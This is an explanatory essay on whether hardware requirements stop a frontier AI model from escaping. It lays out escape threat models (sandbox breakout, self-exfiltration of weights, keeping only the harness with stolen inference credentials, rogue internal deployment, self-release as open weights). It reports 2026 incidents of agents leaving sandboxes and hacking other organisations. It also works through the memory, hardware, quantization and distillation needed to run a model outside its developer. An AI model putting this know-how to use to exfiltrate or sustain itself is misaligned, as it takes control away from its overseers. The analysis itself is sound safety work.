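# Do hardware requirements stop an AI model from escaping?

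## What does the hardware argument say, and what counts as an escape?

The most capable AI models, called frontier models, run on racks of specialised chips in large data centres. Many people in debates about AI safety find this reassuring. They argue that a model that needs such machines cannot escape the company that built it, because it has nowhere else to run. Other people conclude that models have already escaped, citing a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. The two groups often use "escape" for different events. Whether hardware stops an escape depends on which event is meant and on what a model needs in order to run.

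### Models, chips and agents

A large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The developer trains the model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. The stored file does nothing until a computer runs it.

To produce output, a computer has to load the model's weights and do arithmetic with them, a process called inference. It turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It then picks a token, adds it to the text, and goes through the weights again to get the next, so a thousand-token answer takes roughly a thousand passes. An escaped model would therefore need its weights held in memory that the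 processor can read very fast, and it would need the hardware again for every further token.

The processors are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), chips originally made for video games that are good at doing many multiplications at once. Each has a fixed amount of fast memory. If the weights do not fit in one GPU's memory, engineers split them over several GPUs, which then have to exchange results constantly. *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes the usual arrangement, in which eight GPUs share a box called a node and many nodes form a cluster that fills a room.

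Training takes far more of this equipment than inference does. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* puts the training of ChatGPT at about 288 years on a single GPU, or between ten and eleven days on the 10,000 GPUs that OpenAI reportedly used. The institute thought that a British researcher looking for thousands of GPUs set up for AI might find them in two or three places, all of them data centres belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These figures are misleading in an argument about escape, because a stolen model has already been trained. It would need hardware only for inference, which takes much less, though still a substantial amount for a frontier model.

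Only someone who has a model's weights can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their best models as hosted models and keep the weights private. The customer sends text to the provider's machines, which run inference and send back the answer, so the customer needs only an account and an ordinary laptop. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware without asking the developer.

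On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To make it do things, programmers wrap it in a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model a task, reads the reply and carries out any command in it, such as opening a file or fetching a web page. The harness then passes the result back to the model for the next step. The model and harness together make an agent. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport stresses how straightforward the harness is. It is also small, needs no GPU, and can store the agent's instructions and notes as plain text.

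The parts of an agent usually run on separate computers. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes three of these computers in a passage that a commenter quotes under *But have the weights left the server*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The inference server holds the model's weights and answers requests, the scaffold server runs the harness (also called the scaffold), and the execution server carries out the agent's commands. Shlegeris expects these servers to be logically separate almost always, and probably physically separate too. An agent could therefore control the execution server completely and still be unable to reach its own weights.

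### The argument in premises

The hardware argument goes like this:

1. A frontier model runs at a useful speed only on large, specialised machines.
2. Such machines are scarce, and most of them stand in data centres that a few companies own.
3. The owners watch them, so nobody can move a huge set of weights out of one data centre, or run it in another, without someone noticing.
4. A model that got away from its developer would therefore have nowhere to run.

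Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, made a similar argument in June 2026, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. He was commenting on an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its researchers told AI agents to break into deliberately vulnerable computers, copy a model onto them and start it up there, and the better agents usually succeeded. Watkins accepted that self-replication was no longer purely theoretical, but said that for something as powerful as Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest model, it was "not currently feasible, due to the intense resource requirements involved". He put no number on those requirements, and by saying "currently" he allowed that this could change.

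Watkins's point is mainly about the first premise, while the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly has made the case for the third. The file that Palisade's agents moved was about 119 gigabytes. In remarks to the Guardian, repeated in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, O'Reilly asked readers to think how much noise it would make to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every newly hacked machine. For a skilled attacker, he said, that would be like "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". His objection is to moving the weights, and it would hold even if every office in the world had a machine able to run them. A model whose weights got out undetected would still face Watkins's objection about running them.

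*14.1 Would we know if AGI is already born?*, Jaanus's newsletter essay for general readers, gives the usual reasons why a model would struggle to replace big machines with thousands of small ones. Every step of the calculation would have to wait for data from across the world, so a sentence that takes a second in a server room would take hours. The devices would also run hot and slow, and their owners would start asking why. The size of the slowdown depends on how the model is split and how fast the connections are, but the essay is right that there would be one, because the pieces cannot start on the next token until they have finished exchanging results on the last.

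GPUs exist outside the frontier companies, and some can be rented, so the hardware argument fails if it claims that an escaped model would have nowhere to run. A better version accounts for this and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the weights might get out too. Its conclusion is that an escaped copy might well start up somewhere, but could not hold enough hardware, for long enough and without anyone noticing, to cause serious harm. The copy would need suitable machines for as long as it ran, and each machine has an owner who pays for the electricity, tracks its use and can shut it down. The copy might manage on weaker hardware, but then it would run slowly or lose some of the ability that made it worrying.

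The hardware argument rests on quantities that can be checked: how much memory the model needs, what the machines cost, and how closely their owners monitor them. Its strength also depends on when it is made. It would become stronger if future models needed chips that only a handful of data centres own, and weaker if equally capable models could run on cheaper machines.

Defenders of both versions take "escape" to mean that the weights end up running on a different machine, but they rarely say so.

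### What people call an escape

Most of the 2026 headlines used "escape" to mean that a model had got out of a sandbox, which Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI* defines as a restricted testing environment. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of one and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the news under the title *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *But have the weights left the server* demanded that OpenAI show that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer. Several commenters thought such a copy very unlikely because they assumed that the weights were on separate, better-guarded machines, but some of them agreed that OpenAI should show there was none.

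One attempt to clarify the vocabulary is Micah Miner's *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (2026), which is written for school technology offices and sorts the year's cases by what went wrong. In one category, agents exploited a hole in their containment. In another, people misconfigured a test, so an agent had internet access despite being told in its instructions that it had none. In a third, coding assistants stay inside the sandbox but write something that a trusted program outside later runs. The last is a honeypot study, a controlled experiment that offers the model a decoy. These categories are sensible for someone who has to fix the fault, but they don't help much with the hardware question, because none of them depends on where the model's weights were.

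Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery, which human criminals do every day. Breaking out, in the plain sense, is getting beyond the environment that was supposed to hold the agent. Sourbut says AI systems have already done both, and uses the attack on Hugging Face as his running example. He considers full escape and insider infiltration still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". So people who disagree about whether AI has escaped may agree on all the facts and just mean different things by "escape".

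For the hardware argument, it is useful to divide cases slightly more finely, according to which machine does the inference. This separates five things that people call escape or that leave a model equally loose.

In a breakout, an agent acts outside its sandbox while the model keeps running where it was. The sandbox encloses the execution server, and the weights are somewhere else. The agent may be issuing commands on a stranger's computer, but each command still comes from the same inference server, so the weights don't have to move. The agent doesn't always have to break anything, either. Miner cites work by Pillar Security on coding assistants, including the editor Cursor, in which the agent wrote to a configuration file and Cursor itself then executed the command.

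Most people picture an escape as self-exfiltration, in which a model brings about the copying of its own weights to somewhere beyond its developer's control. Copying the weights and running the copy are separate stages that are easy to confuse. The copy arrives as an inert file on a disk, and something must then load it onto a machine with enough memory and keep that machine going. The developer fails the test that the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed in 2023 only once the copy is running there. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration* quotes that test as whether the model is "running on your servers". The copy might rent the machine or hijack it, or a willing human might provide it. These cases are very different, and the hardware argument has to address each of them.

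An agent can also leave its weights behind and take only the harness. A commenter under *But have the weights left the server* observes that all an AI needs for continuity is "valid credentials to run inference". The agent's instructions, notes and record of work are text, which a cheap computer can hold. From there the harness could send requests to a hosted model through somebody's account, as any customer's software does, and the inference would run on the provider's machine. Whether or not this counts as the same AI, an agent with the same model, notes and task would in practice carry on from where it stopped.

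A model can also count as escaped without leaving its developer's computers. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* popularised the term "rogue deployment", which includes the case of an AI that runs unmonitored in its developer's own data centre. A rogue internal deployment consists of agents running inside an AI company without human knowledge or permission. The inference happens on the company's own chips, alongside its legitimate work. Of Sourbut's four labels, insider infiltration seems the nearest.

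Open-weight models are an unusual case because nobody needs to steal them. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke imagines a hosted model escaping by releasing its own weights openly. He thinks the developer would probably recognise the model before long but could do nothing about it, because "Once the weights are out, they're out." If the United States made hosting them illegal, he expects someone would host them elsewhere. His point that a release can't be undone applies equally to weights that a company publishes on purpose.

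How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Simon Willison (2026) quoted the day after OpenAI's disclosure, believes that an open-weight model from 2025, in a purpose-built harness, could get out of a sandbox in the same way and hack into things on most networks. He stated this as a belief, not a test result. If he is right, an AI could do that kind of damage without frontier weights. A frontier model could also stay where it was and set up an agent around a downloaded open-weight model, with instructions it chose. Inference would then happen on whatever machine could hold the smaller model.

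## How much hardware does a frontier model need to run?

To run at full speed, a model needs enough fast memory to hold all its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a near-frontier open-weight model that the Chinese company released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The weights fit in a single machine with eight large GPUs, which is expensive but far smaller than a data centre.

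K3 is a reasonable stand-in for the closed models of that summer. According to its model card, K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can get work done through a computer's command line, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. But K3 scored only 43.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with Fable 5's 53.3.

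### Memory and speed

The memory that a model needs follows from its size and from how precisely the computer stores each parameter:

*memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ 8 + working memory*

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Developers get the smaller size by rounding the weights, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

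Most of the working memory is a cache. The model stores some intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. In an ordinary design, the cache grows in proportion to the context (the text the model is taking into account), and each conversation needs its own cache. K3 limits this growth by keeping a fixed-size summary in 69 of its 93 layers, so only the other 24 have a cache that grows. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of an open-source program for running models, puts one layer's summary at about the size of an ordinary layer's cache for a few thousand tokens. The summary therefore takes more memory than an ordinary cache would for a short question, but far less for a context of a million tokens.

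Speed depends on how fast the chips can read their memory, because every token takes another pass through the weights. With a single user, fetching the weights generally takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives a simple ceiling:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes memory can deliver each second. If a model reads 100 gigabytes (GB) for every token and the memory delivers 1,000 GB a second, the model cannot produce more than ten tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

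The two formulas use different parameter counts for a mixture of experts, a design that reads only a small part of what it stores for each token. Most of K3's parameters are in blocks called experts, and almost every layer has 896 of them. For each token, a small component called the router picks 16 of a layer's experts, and the rest are not used. K3 therefore uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, less than 4%, and needs about as much arithmetic as a conventional model with 104 billion parameters.

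The saving doesn't extend to storage. The next token may need a different 16 experts, and the router chooses them only when the token reaches that layer, so all 896 must be stored where the processors can reach them quickly. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, advises readers to choose the amount of memory based on the total parameter count and to expect speed to depend on the active parameters. The first formula therefore requires K3's total of 2.8 trillion parameters, and the fact that K3 uses only 104 billion for each token doesn't mean it would run on a good desktop.

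### What Kimi K3 runs on

At exactly 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 TB. Hyperstack downloaded the files and measured about 1.56 TB. Part of the difference comes from the storage format, which adds a scaling number for every 32 weights. The rest comes from parts that Moonshot kept out of the 4-bit format. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists these parts from the model's configuration file, including the attention layers and two shared experts that every token passes through.

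Nvidia's B200 has a nominal 192 GB of memory, so eight of them hold 1,536 GB. The model's weights alone exceed that by about 25 GB, and running it takes additional working memory. The vLLM developers therefore list 16 B200s as the minimum. The newer B300 has 288 GB, so eight of them hold 2,304 GB, which leaves more than 740 GB free once the weights are loaded. A user who did the same calculation on the Moonshot AI discussion page thought this was enough headroom. But the vLLM developers write that the model "can barely fit", probably because they are thinking of a service with many users, whose caches all take up memory.

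In vLLM's test on eight GPUs of the B300's generation, K3 produced 111 tokens a second for a single user, far faster than anyone reads. Based on K3's published dimensions, the GPUs have to read roughly 137 GB for each token. At 4 bits, 104 billion parameters would take up only 52 GB, but the parts of the model that every token uses are mostly still stored at 16 bits. Eight B300s can together read about 64,000 GB a second, which would allow around 470 tokens a second, about four times the speed vLLM measured. Much of the difference is probably due to communication, since the GPUs have to combine their results in every layer. Doubling the number of GPUs to 16 raised the speed only from 111 to 118 tokens a second.

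The vLLM developers gained far more from software. They added a small draft model that predicts the next few tokens. K3 then checks all the predictions in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. On 16 GPUs, this raised the speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The method works best on predictable text. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding tasks and about 2.6 in creative writing.

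Older chips can run K3 too. The day after the weights came out, Hyperstack started it on 32 H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022 and which have 80 GB of memory each. The GPUs were in four machines connected by ordinary Ethernet. About 20 H100s have enough memory to hold the weights, but Hyperstack's method splits every layer into equal slices, one for each GPU, and K3's dimensions allow 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 slices. With 16, each slice would be too big for an H100, so Hyperstack needed 32. Each machine first downloaded a complete copy of the files, which took about half an hour. The model was ready to answer 11 minutes after the software started.

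Hyperstack's guide describes K3's context of about a million tokens as fully intact, and the server did advertise that length. But the server's log shows that the cache had room for only 140,352 tokens, a limit the guide doesn't discuss. The cache took up 3.62 GB on each GPU. At that rate, a million tokens would need about 27 GB per GPU, roughly twice what was available. The cluster could work on a long book, but not on the largest inputs K3 accepts.

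The ready-made configurations in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* use a similar amount of hardware for one copy of the model, either 32 H200s (which have more memory than H100s) or 16 GB200s.

In at least one case, three months of progress did not raise the hardware requirement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October 2026, describes K3's successor as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which means that the company trained the existing model further instead of building a bigger one. The download page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, again lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so in the same format the weights need the same memory as before. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, the new model scored 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reports 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

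### One working copy or millions of users

K3 can run on eight GPUs, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more. According to Hyperstack, this is because inference becomes more efficient when more chips share very fast connections. The larger setup lowers the cost of each token, which matters to a company that sells billions of them.

The efficiency comes from batching. A provider gathers tokens from many conversations, reads each expert's weights once, and applies them to every token that needs that expert. Since the router sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, an average expert gets one token in 56. Giving every expert a reasonably large batch therefore takes many simultaneous conversations, which all need memory for their caches. Spreading the experts over dozens of GPUs frees up that memory, and fast connections carry each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a shorter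 set of instructions for operators, lists eight GPUs as the minimum and several machines for "real production traffic".

vLLM's measurements give an idea of how much batching is worth. A single user getting 111 tokens a second from eight GPUs is getting about 14 tokens per GPU. In its high-throughput configurations vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per GPU. The two figures may not count tokens in quite the same way, since throughput figures often include the text that a model reads as well as the text it writes. Even so, a GPU in a busy service does vastly more work than one that serves a single person.

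Running one copy of K3 takes eight GPUs, but serving it to many users takes far more. If a million people use K3 at the same moment and each receives 20 tokens a second, the provider needs about 10,000 GPUs, assuming each GPU generates 2,000 tokens a second.

People who make the hardware argument often conflate these two numbers. An escaped copy would have no customers to serve and no training to do. Jeff Watkins cited the "intense resource requirements" of a model like Mythos, which could mean either number. His objection is strong if an escaped model needs a company's whole fleet, but much weaker if it needs one or a few machines of a kind that many organisations own.

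The minimum hardware can also run more than one agent at once. Hyperstack's server was set to handle up to 49 simultaneous requests using the same copy of the weights. If all 49 were active, they would have had to share the 140,352 tokens of cache, leaving fewer than 3,000 each. Fewer agents could have run at once with a useful amount of context.

### What slower hardware costs

Someone without eight large GPUs could keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than GPU memory and comes in larger amounts but is much slower. A well-equipped server reads this memory at something like 500 GB a second, less than a hundredth of the combined speed of eight B300s. By the speed formula, K3 could then produce at most three or four tokens a second. A fast solid-state disk reads perhaps 10 GB a second. If the machine had to read the weights for each token from disk, every token would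 take about 14 seconds.

A hobbyist ran DeepSeek's R1, an earlier open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters, from ordinary memory on an old workstation. It produced about one token a second, and he or she compared the wait for a complicated answer to waiting for an email. K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters per token, so it would be even slower on that machine, even if its weights fit in memory.

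Mixed arrangements, in which a GPU holds the most heavily used weights and ordinary memory holds the rest, fall in between. On the Moonshot AI discussion page, the user who had calculated the memory requirements was curious about a workstation with a terabyte of ordinary memory and two 32 GB GPUs. That is too little memory for the published files, so K3 would have to be compressed further to fit.

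Linking several machines solves the storage problem without giving up fast memory, but it can slow the model down, depending on how fast the connections are. vLLM's 16 GPUs, which had very fast connections, ran slightly faster than eight. The vLLM developers warn that network bandwidth can limit each user's speed when the model's experts are spread widely. Ordinary Ethernet, which Hyperstack's cluster used, is much slower than the connections inside a machine.

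Slow output matters more for an agent than for a person who asks one question overnight, because an agent works through long chains of reasoning and commands. A task that needs 100,000 tokens of output would take 15 minutes at 111 tokens a second, about eight hours at three or four tokens a second, and more than a day at one token a second. If the hardware had to read everything from disk, the task would take over two weeks. A model can therefore run on slow hardware, but an agent running this way could easily be too slow to react to a defender working at normal speed.

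### How large are the closed models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their best models secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. One method works backwards from the speed formula. If a company sells a model's output cheaply and delivers it fast, the model probably reads few bytes per token. Erdil (2024) applied this reasoning in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI was delivering GPT-4o two to three times as fast as the older GPT-4 Turbo, at a third of the price. Erdil assumed the original GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and estimated that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Erdil warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Erdil also expected models to stop shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation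 would be larger than GPT-4. These 2024 estimates are a poor guide to the sizes of models in 2026.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses a newer method, which estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model must have stored any arbitrary fact it knows, such as the year an obscure museum opened, because it can't work the fact out by reasoning. Earlier research suggests that models store between two and four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more of these facts should have more parameters.

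Li, chief scientist at the startup Pine AI, put together 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many of the hardest ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist. He gave the questions to open-weight models whose sizes are public and fitted a line relating their scores to their sizes. In the current version, which uses 93 models, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. He can then use the line to estimate a closed model's size from its score. For mixture-of-experts models, the score correlates more closely with total parameters than with active ones, and the total determines how much memory a model needs.

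The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion. These numbers spread quickly on social media, but Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found that a discrepancy between the paper and its code had inflated them. Li subtracted points for wrong answers, and the code raised any tier's negative score to zero, which the paper said it did not do. This helped small models most because they often guess wrongly. Raising their scores flattened the fitted line relating score to model size, so the high scores of frontier models translated into enormous size estimates.

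They also judged about 9% of the questions to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. After correcting both problems as far as they could, Benjamin and Lawrence got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They took the size of the drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to its settings to give a reliable specific number, and they did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size.

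Li agreed in a reply under the critique, writing that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models for now. When he varied the scoring rules and the set of open models, his estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

His revised paper no longer subtracts points for wrong answers, drops 89 faulty questions and reports ranges. The new estimates are about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and about 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6. The ranges are wide because scores rise slowly with size, so if a model scores eight points above or below the line for its size, the estimate is off by a factor of 3.2. The ranges may still be too narrow at the top, because the line is based on only three models with about a trillion parameters or more: DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, and two earlier Kimi models, with roughly 1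 trillion each.

Refusals also make models look smaller than they are, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. The revised paper puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters, about a seventh of its estimate for Opus 4.6. Li, who thinks the later model refuses more often, treats such figures as lower bounds.

The table converts the estimates into memory at 4 bits per parameter. The last column gives the number of 288 GB GPUs needed to hold the weights, not counting working memory.

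| Model | Estimate | Parameters (trillions) | Weights at 4 bits (TB) | 288 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Li, first version | 9.7 | 4.85 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | Benjamin and Lawrence | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Li, revised | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) | 2.35 (0.75–7.55) | 9 (3–27) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Li, first version | 5.3 | 2.65 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Li, revised | 1.6 (0.5–5.1) | 0.8 (0.25–2.55) | 3 (1–9) |
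| Claude Fable 5 | Li, revised | 3.5 (1.1–11.2) | 1.75 (0.55–5.6) | 7 (2–20) |

Real files would be somewhat larger. K3's files were about 11% larger than the 4-bit figure. The developers may also store their models at 8 or 16 bits, which would double or quadruple the memory needed. These estimates don't cover the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

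The uncertainty is large, but it has a limited effect on the hardware argument. On the first version's figure, which Li has since replaced, GPT-5.5 would need three eight-GPU machines if stored at 4 bits. At worst, with the top of the revised range stored at 16 bits, it would need about 105 GPUs, or 14 such machines. Very few people could assemble that much equipment unnoticed, but it is only about a hundredth of the 10,000 GPUs that OpenAI reportedly used to train ChatGPT.

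## How far do quantization and distillation lower the requirement?

An escaped model would need less hardware if someone shrank it first. Quantization does this by storing each weight in fewer bits. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the large one. Quantization can't shrink a model like Kimi K3 much further, because Moonshot already publishes it at 4 bits. Distillation can reduce the hardware requirement much further, but it produces a different and usually weaker model.

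### How quantization works

Developers usually train a model with 16 bits for each weight, which allows 65,536 different values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid and stores the number of that point. Each small group of weights has its own grid spacing, called the scale.

Suppose a group consists of the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.70. A simple 4-bit grid runs from −7 to 7. The largest weight has to fit on it, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 3, −1, 1 and −7. When the model runs, the computer multiplies these by the scale again and gets 0.30, −0.10, 0.10 and −0.70, which is close to what it started with. With fewer bits, the same procedure does more damage:

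| Original weight | 4 bits (scale 0.10) | 3 bits (scale 0.23) | 2 bits (scale 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0 |
| −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

At 2 bits, three of the four weights round to zero, because the one large weight widens the grid spacing for the whole group. Smaller groups limit this problem but need more scales, and a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) quantized coding models from 16 bits to 4, and the files shrank by a factor of about 3.4 instead of 4.

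Most people who quantize a model do it after training. They run sample text through the finished model (Mehboob and colleagues used 256 samples) to find which rounding errors matter most, then round in a way that keeps those errors small. This takes very little computing compared with training. A developer can also simulate the rounding during the last part of training, so that the weights adapt to it. This usually preserves more accuracy but requires training hardware and suitable data. OpenAI used this second method for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, and Moonshot used it for Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of K3.

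### What a model loses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 8 barely lowers its performance. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models as customer-service agents. The models had to use software tools to solve simulated customers' problems, some at a shop and others at a phone company. At 8 bits, no model's score fell significantly in either setting.

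Scores also stayed about the same at 4 bits, but one model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, called tools it didn't have much more often. In the phone-company tasks, these calls rose from 19.5% of its tool calls at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits, yet its score only fell from 66.7% to 65.4%. The test allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only the successes with at most two failed calls, the 4-bit version scored about 17 points lower than the 16-bit version. Alibaba's Qwen models rarely called tools they didn't have at either precision.

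An agent on someone else's network might be caught before it has failed ten times, since a failed command can leave a log entry or set off an alarm. The test scores may therefore understate how much 4-bit weights would hinder an escaped model.

Mehboob and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour could change while its score stayed about the same. None of their four coding models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits. But with one quantization method, the number of solutions the smallest model wrote without running any code fell from 17 to none, while the number it reached by running and revising its code rose from 10 to 25. The problems were very hard for these models, the best of which solved only 14% of the easy and medium ones, so a moderate loss could easily have gone unnoticed. The largest model did drop by about three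 points.

Earlier work found larger losses on realistic tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit weights lowered agents' performance by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. Results like these can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), the 8-bit version of a Qwen model scored 35 points higher than the 4-bit version at recovering from failed tool calls with one prompt, and 50 points lower with another.

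Below 4 bits, short tests become a poor guide to how well an agent will work. Kim (2026) reports in *NariQ* that a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, almost the same as the original's 97.7%. But on DeepSWE, where a typical programming task takes an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes, it solved only 63% as many tasks as the original. None of the other published versions at 3 bits or fewer that Kim lists got above 72%.

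Kim thought that the usual methods were protecting the wrong things, because they measure rounding errors on short passages of web text. Kim instead measured them on text that the model had written during long agent sessions, and gave more bits to the parts of the model where rounding did the most harm. The resulting files did much better:

| Bits per weight | File size (GB) | DeepSWE tasks solved (of 113) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | AIME (%) |
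|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 | 44 | 62.6 | 97.7 |
| 3.0 | 10.1 | 47 | 63.8 | 98.3 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 | 46 | 60.2 | 96.5 |
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 33 | 52.4 | 86.0 |

The 16-bit file also includes components for images and faster output, which the others leave out. The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit versions match the original within the margin of error, but the 2-bit version is clearly worse. The smaller files also run faster. On one workstation GPU, the 3-bit version produced 89 tokens a second and the 2-bit version produced 112.

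Kim ran these tests of Kim's own method on a single model, with one attempt at each DeepSWE task. Kimi K3 is about a hundred times larger than that model and might lose more or less performance at 2.5 bits.

Quantizing below 2 bits would probably gain little. Information theory sets a minimum average error for rounding to a given number of bits, and Kim notes that the best current methods are within about 10% of that minimum at 2 bits. Further improvement therefore has to come mainly from choosing how many bits each part of the model gets. Kim also tried storing a few parts at 1 bit, but restoring them to 2 bits brought the model's output noticeably closer to the original's and took almost no extra memory.

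Quantization can shrink a 16-bit model to roughly a quarter of its size before the loss of quality becomes serious, but K3's developer has already reduced most of its weights to 4 bits, which leaves 1.56 TB of files. At 2.5 bits per weight, the model would take up about 875 GB and fit on four B300s instead of eight. At 2 bits it would take up 700 GB, still too much for 21 gaming cards with 32 GB each. The estimates for GPT-5.5 and the Claude models in the previous section also assumed 4 bits, so dividing them by four again would count the same saving twice.

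The working memory, or cache, takes up space separately from the weights, so storing the weights in fewer bits does not shrink it. Even for the 27-billion-parameter model, Kim lists compressing the cache to fit long contexts on a 16 GB card as future work.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) answers a collection of questions, often writing out its reasoning. Another model (the student), usually smaller and already pretrained, then trains on the answers. For each token, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher chose more probable.

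Someone with access to the teacher's weights can use more information than the text. For every token, the teacher calculates a probability for each possible continuation, and the student can learn to reproduce all of them by minimising

*loss = average over tokens of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)*

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Kim used the same formula to tune the quantized files, with the 16-bit original as the teacher. But a quantized file contains a rounded version of the original's weights, while a distilled student has its own weights and can be any size.

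The extra training can be short. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions made s1-32B by training a Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Epoch AI lists s1-32B at 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the Qwen model it was based on at 47%. DeepSeek used far more material, about 800,000 examples, to make small versions of R1 that January. Both projects started with models that had already had an enormous amount of ordinary training, paid for by someone else. Training a good small model from scratch would cost much more.

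DeepSeek's update to R1 in May 2025 shows what a student keeps. The company distilled the new model, which has 671 billion parameters, into a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. Alibaba had made its own finished model from the same base, so there is something to compare the student with. DeepSeek published these scores:

| Test | Teacher: R1, May 2025 (%) | Student: 8 billion parameters (%) | Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (%) |
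|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 91.4 | 86.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.5 | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.0 | 61.1 | 62.0 |

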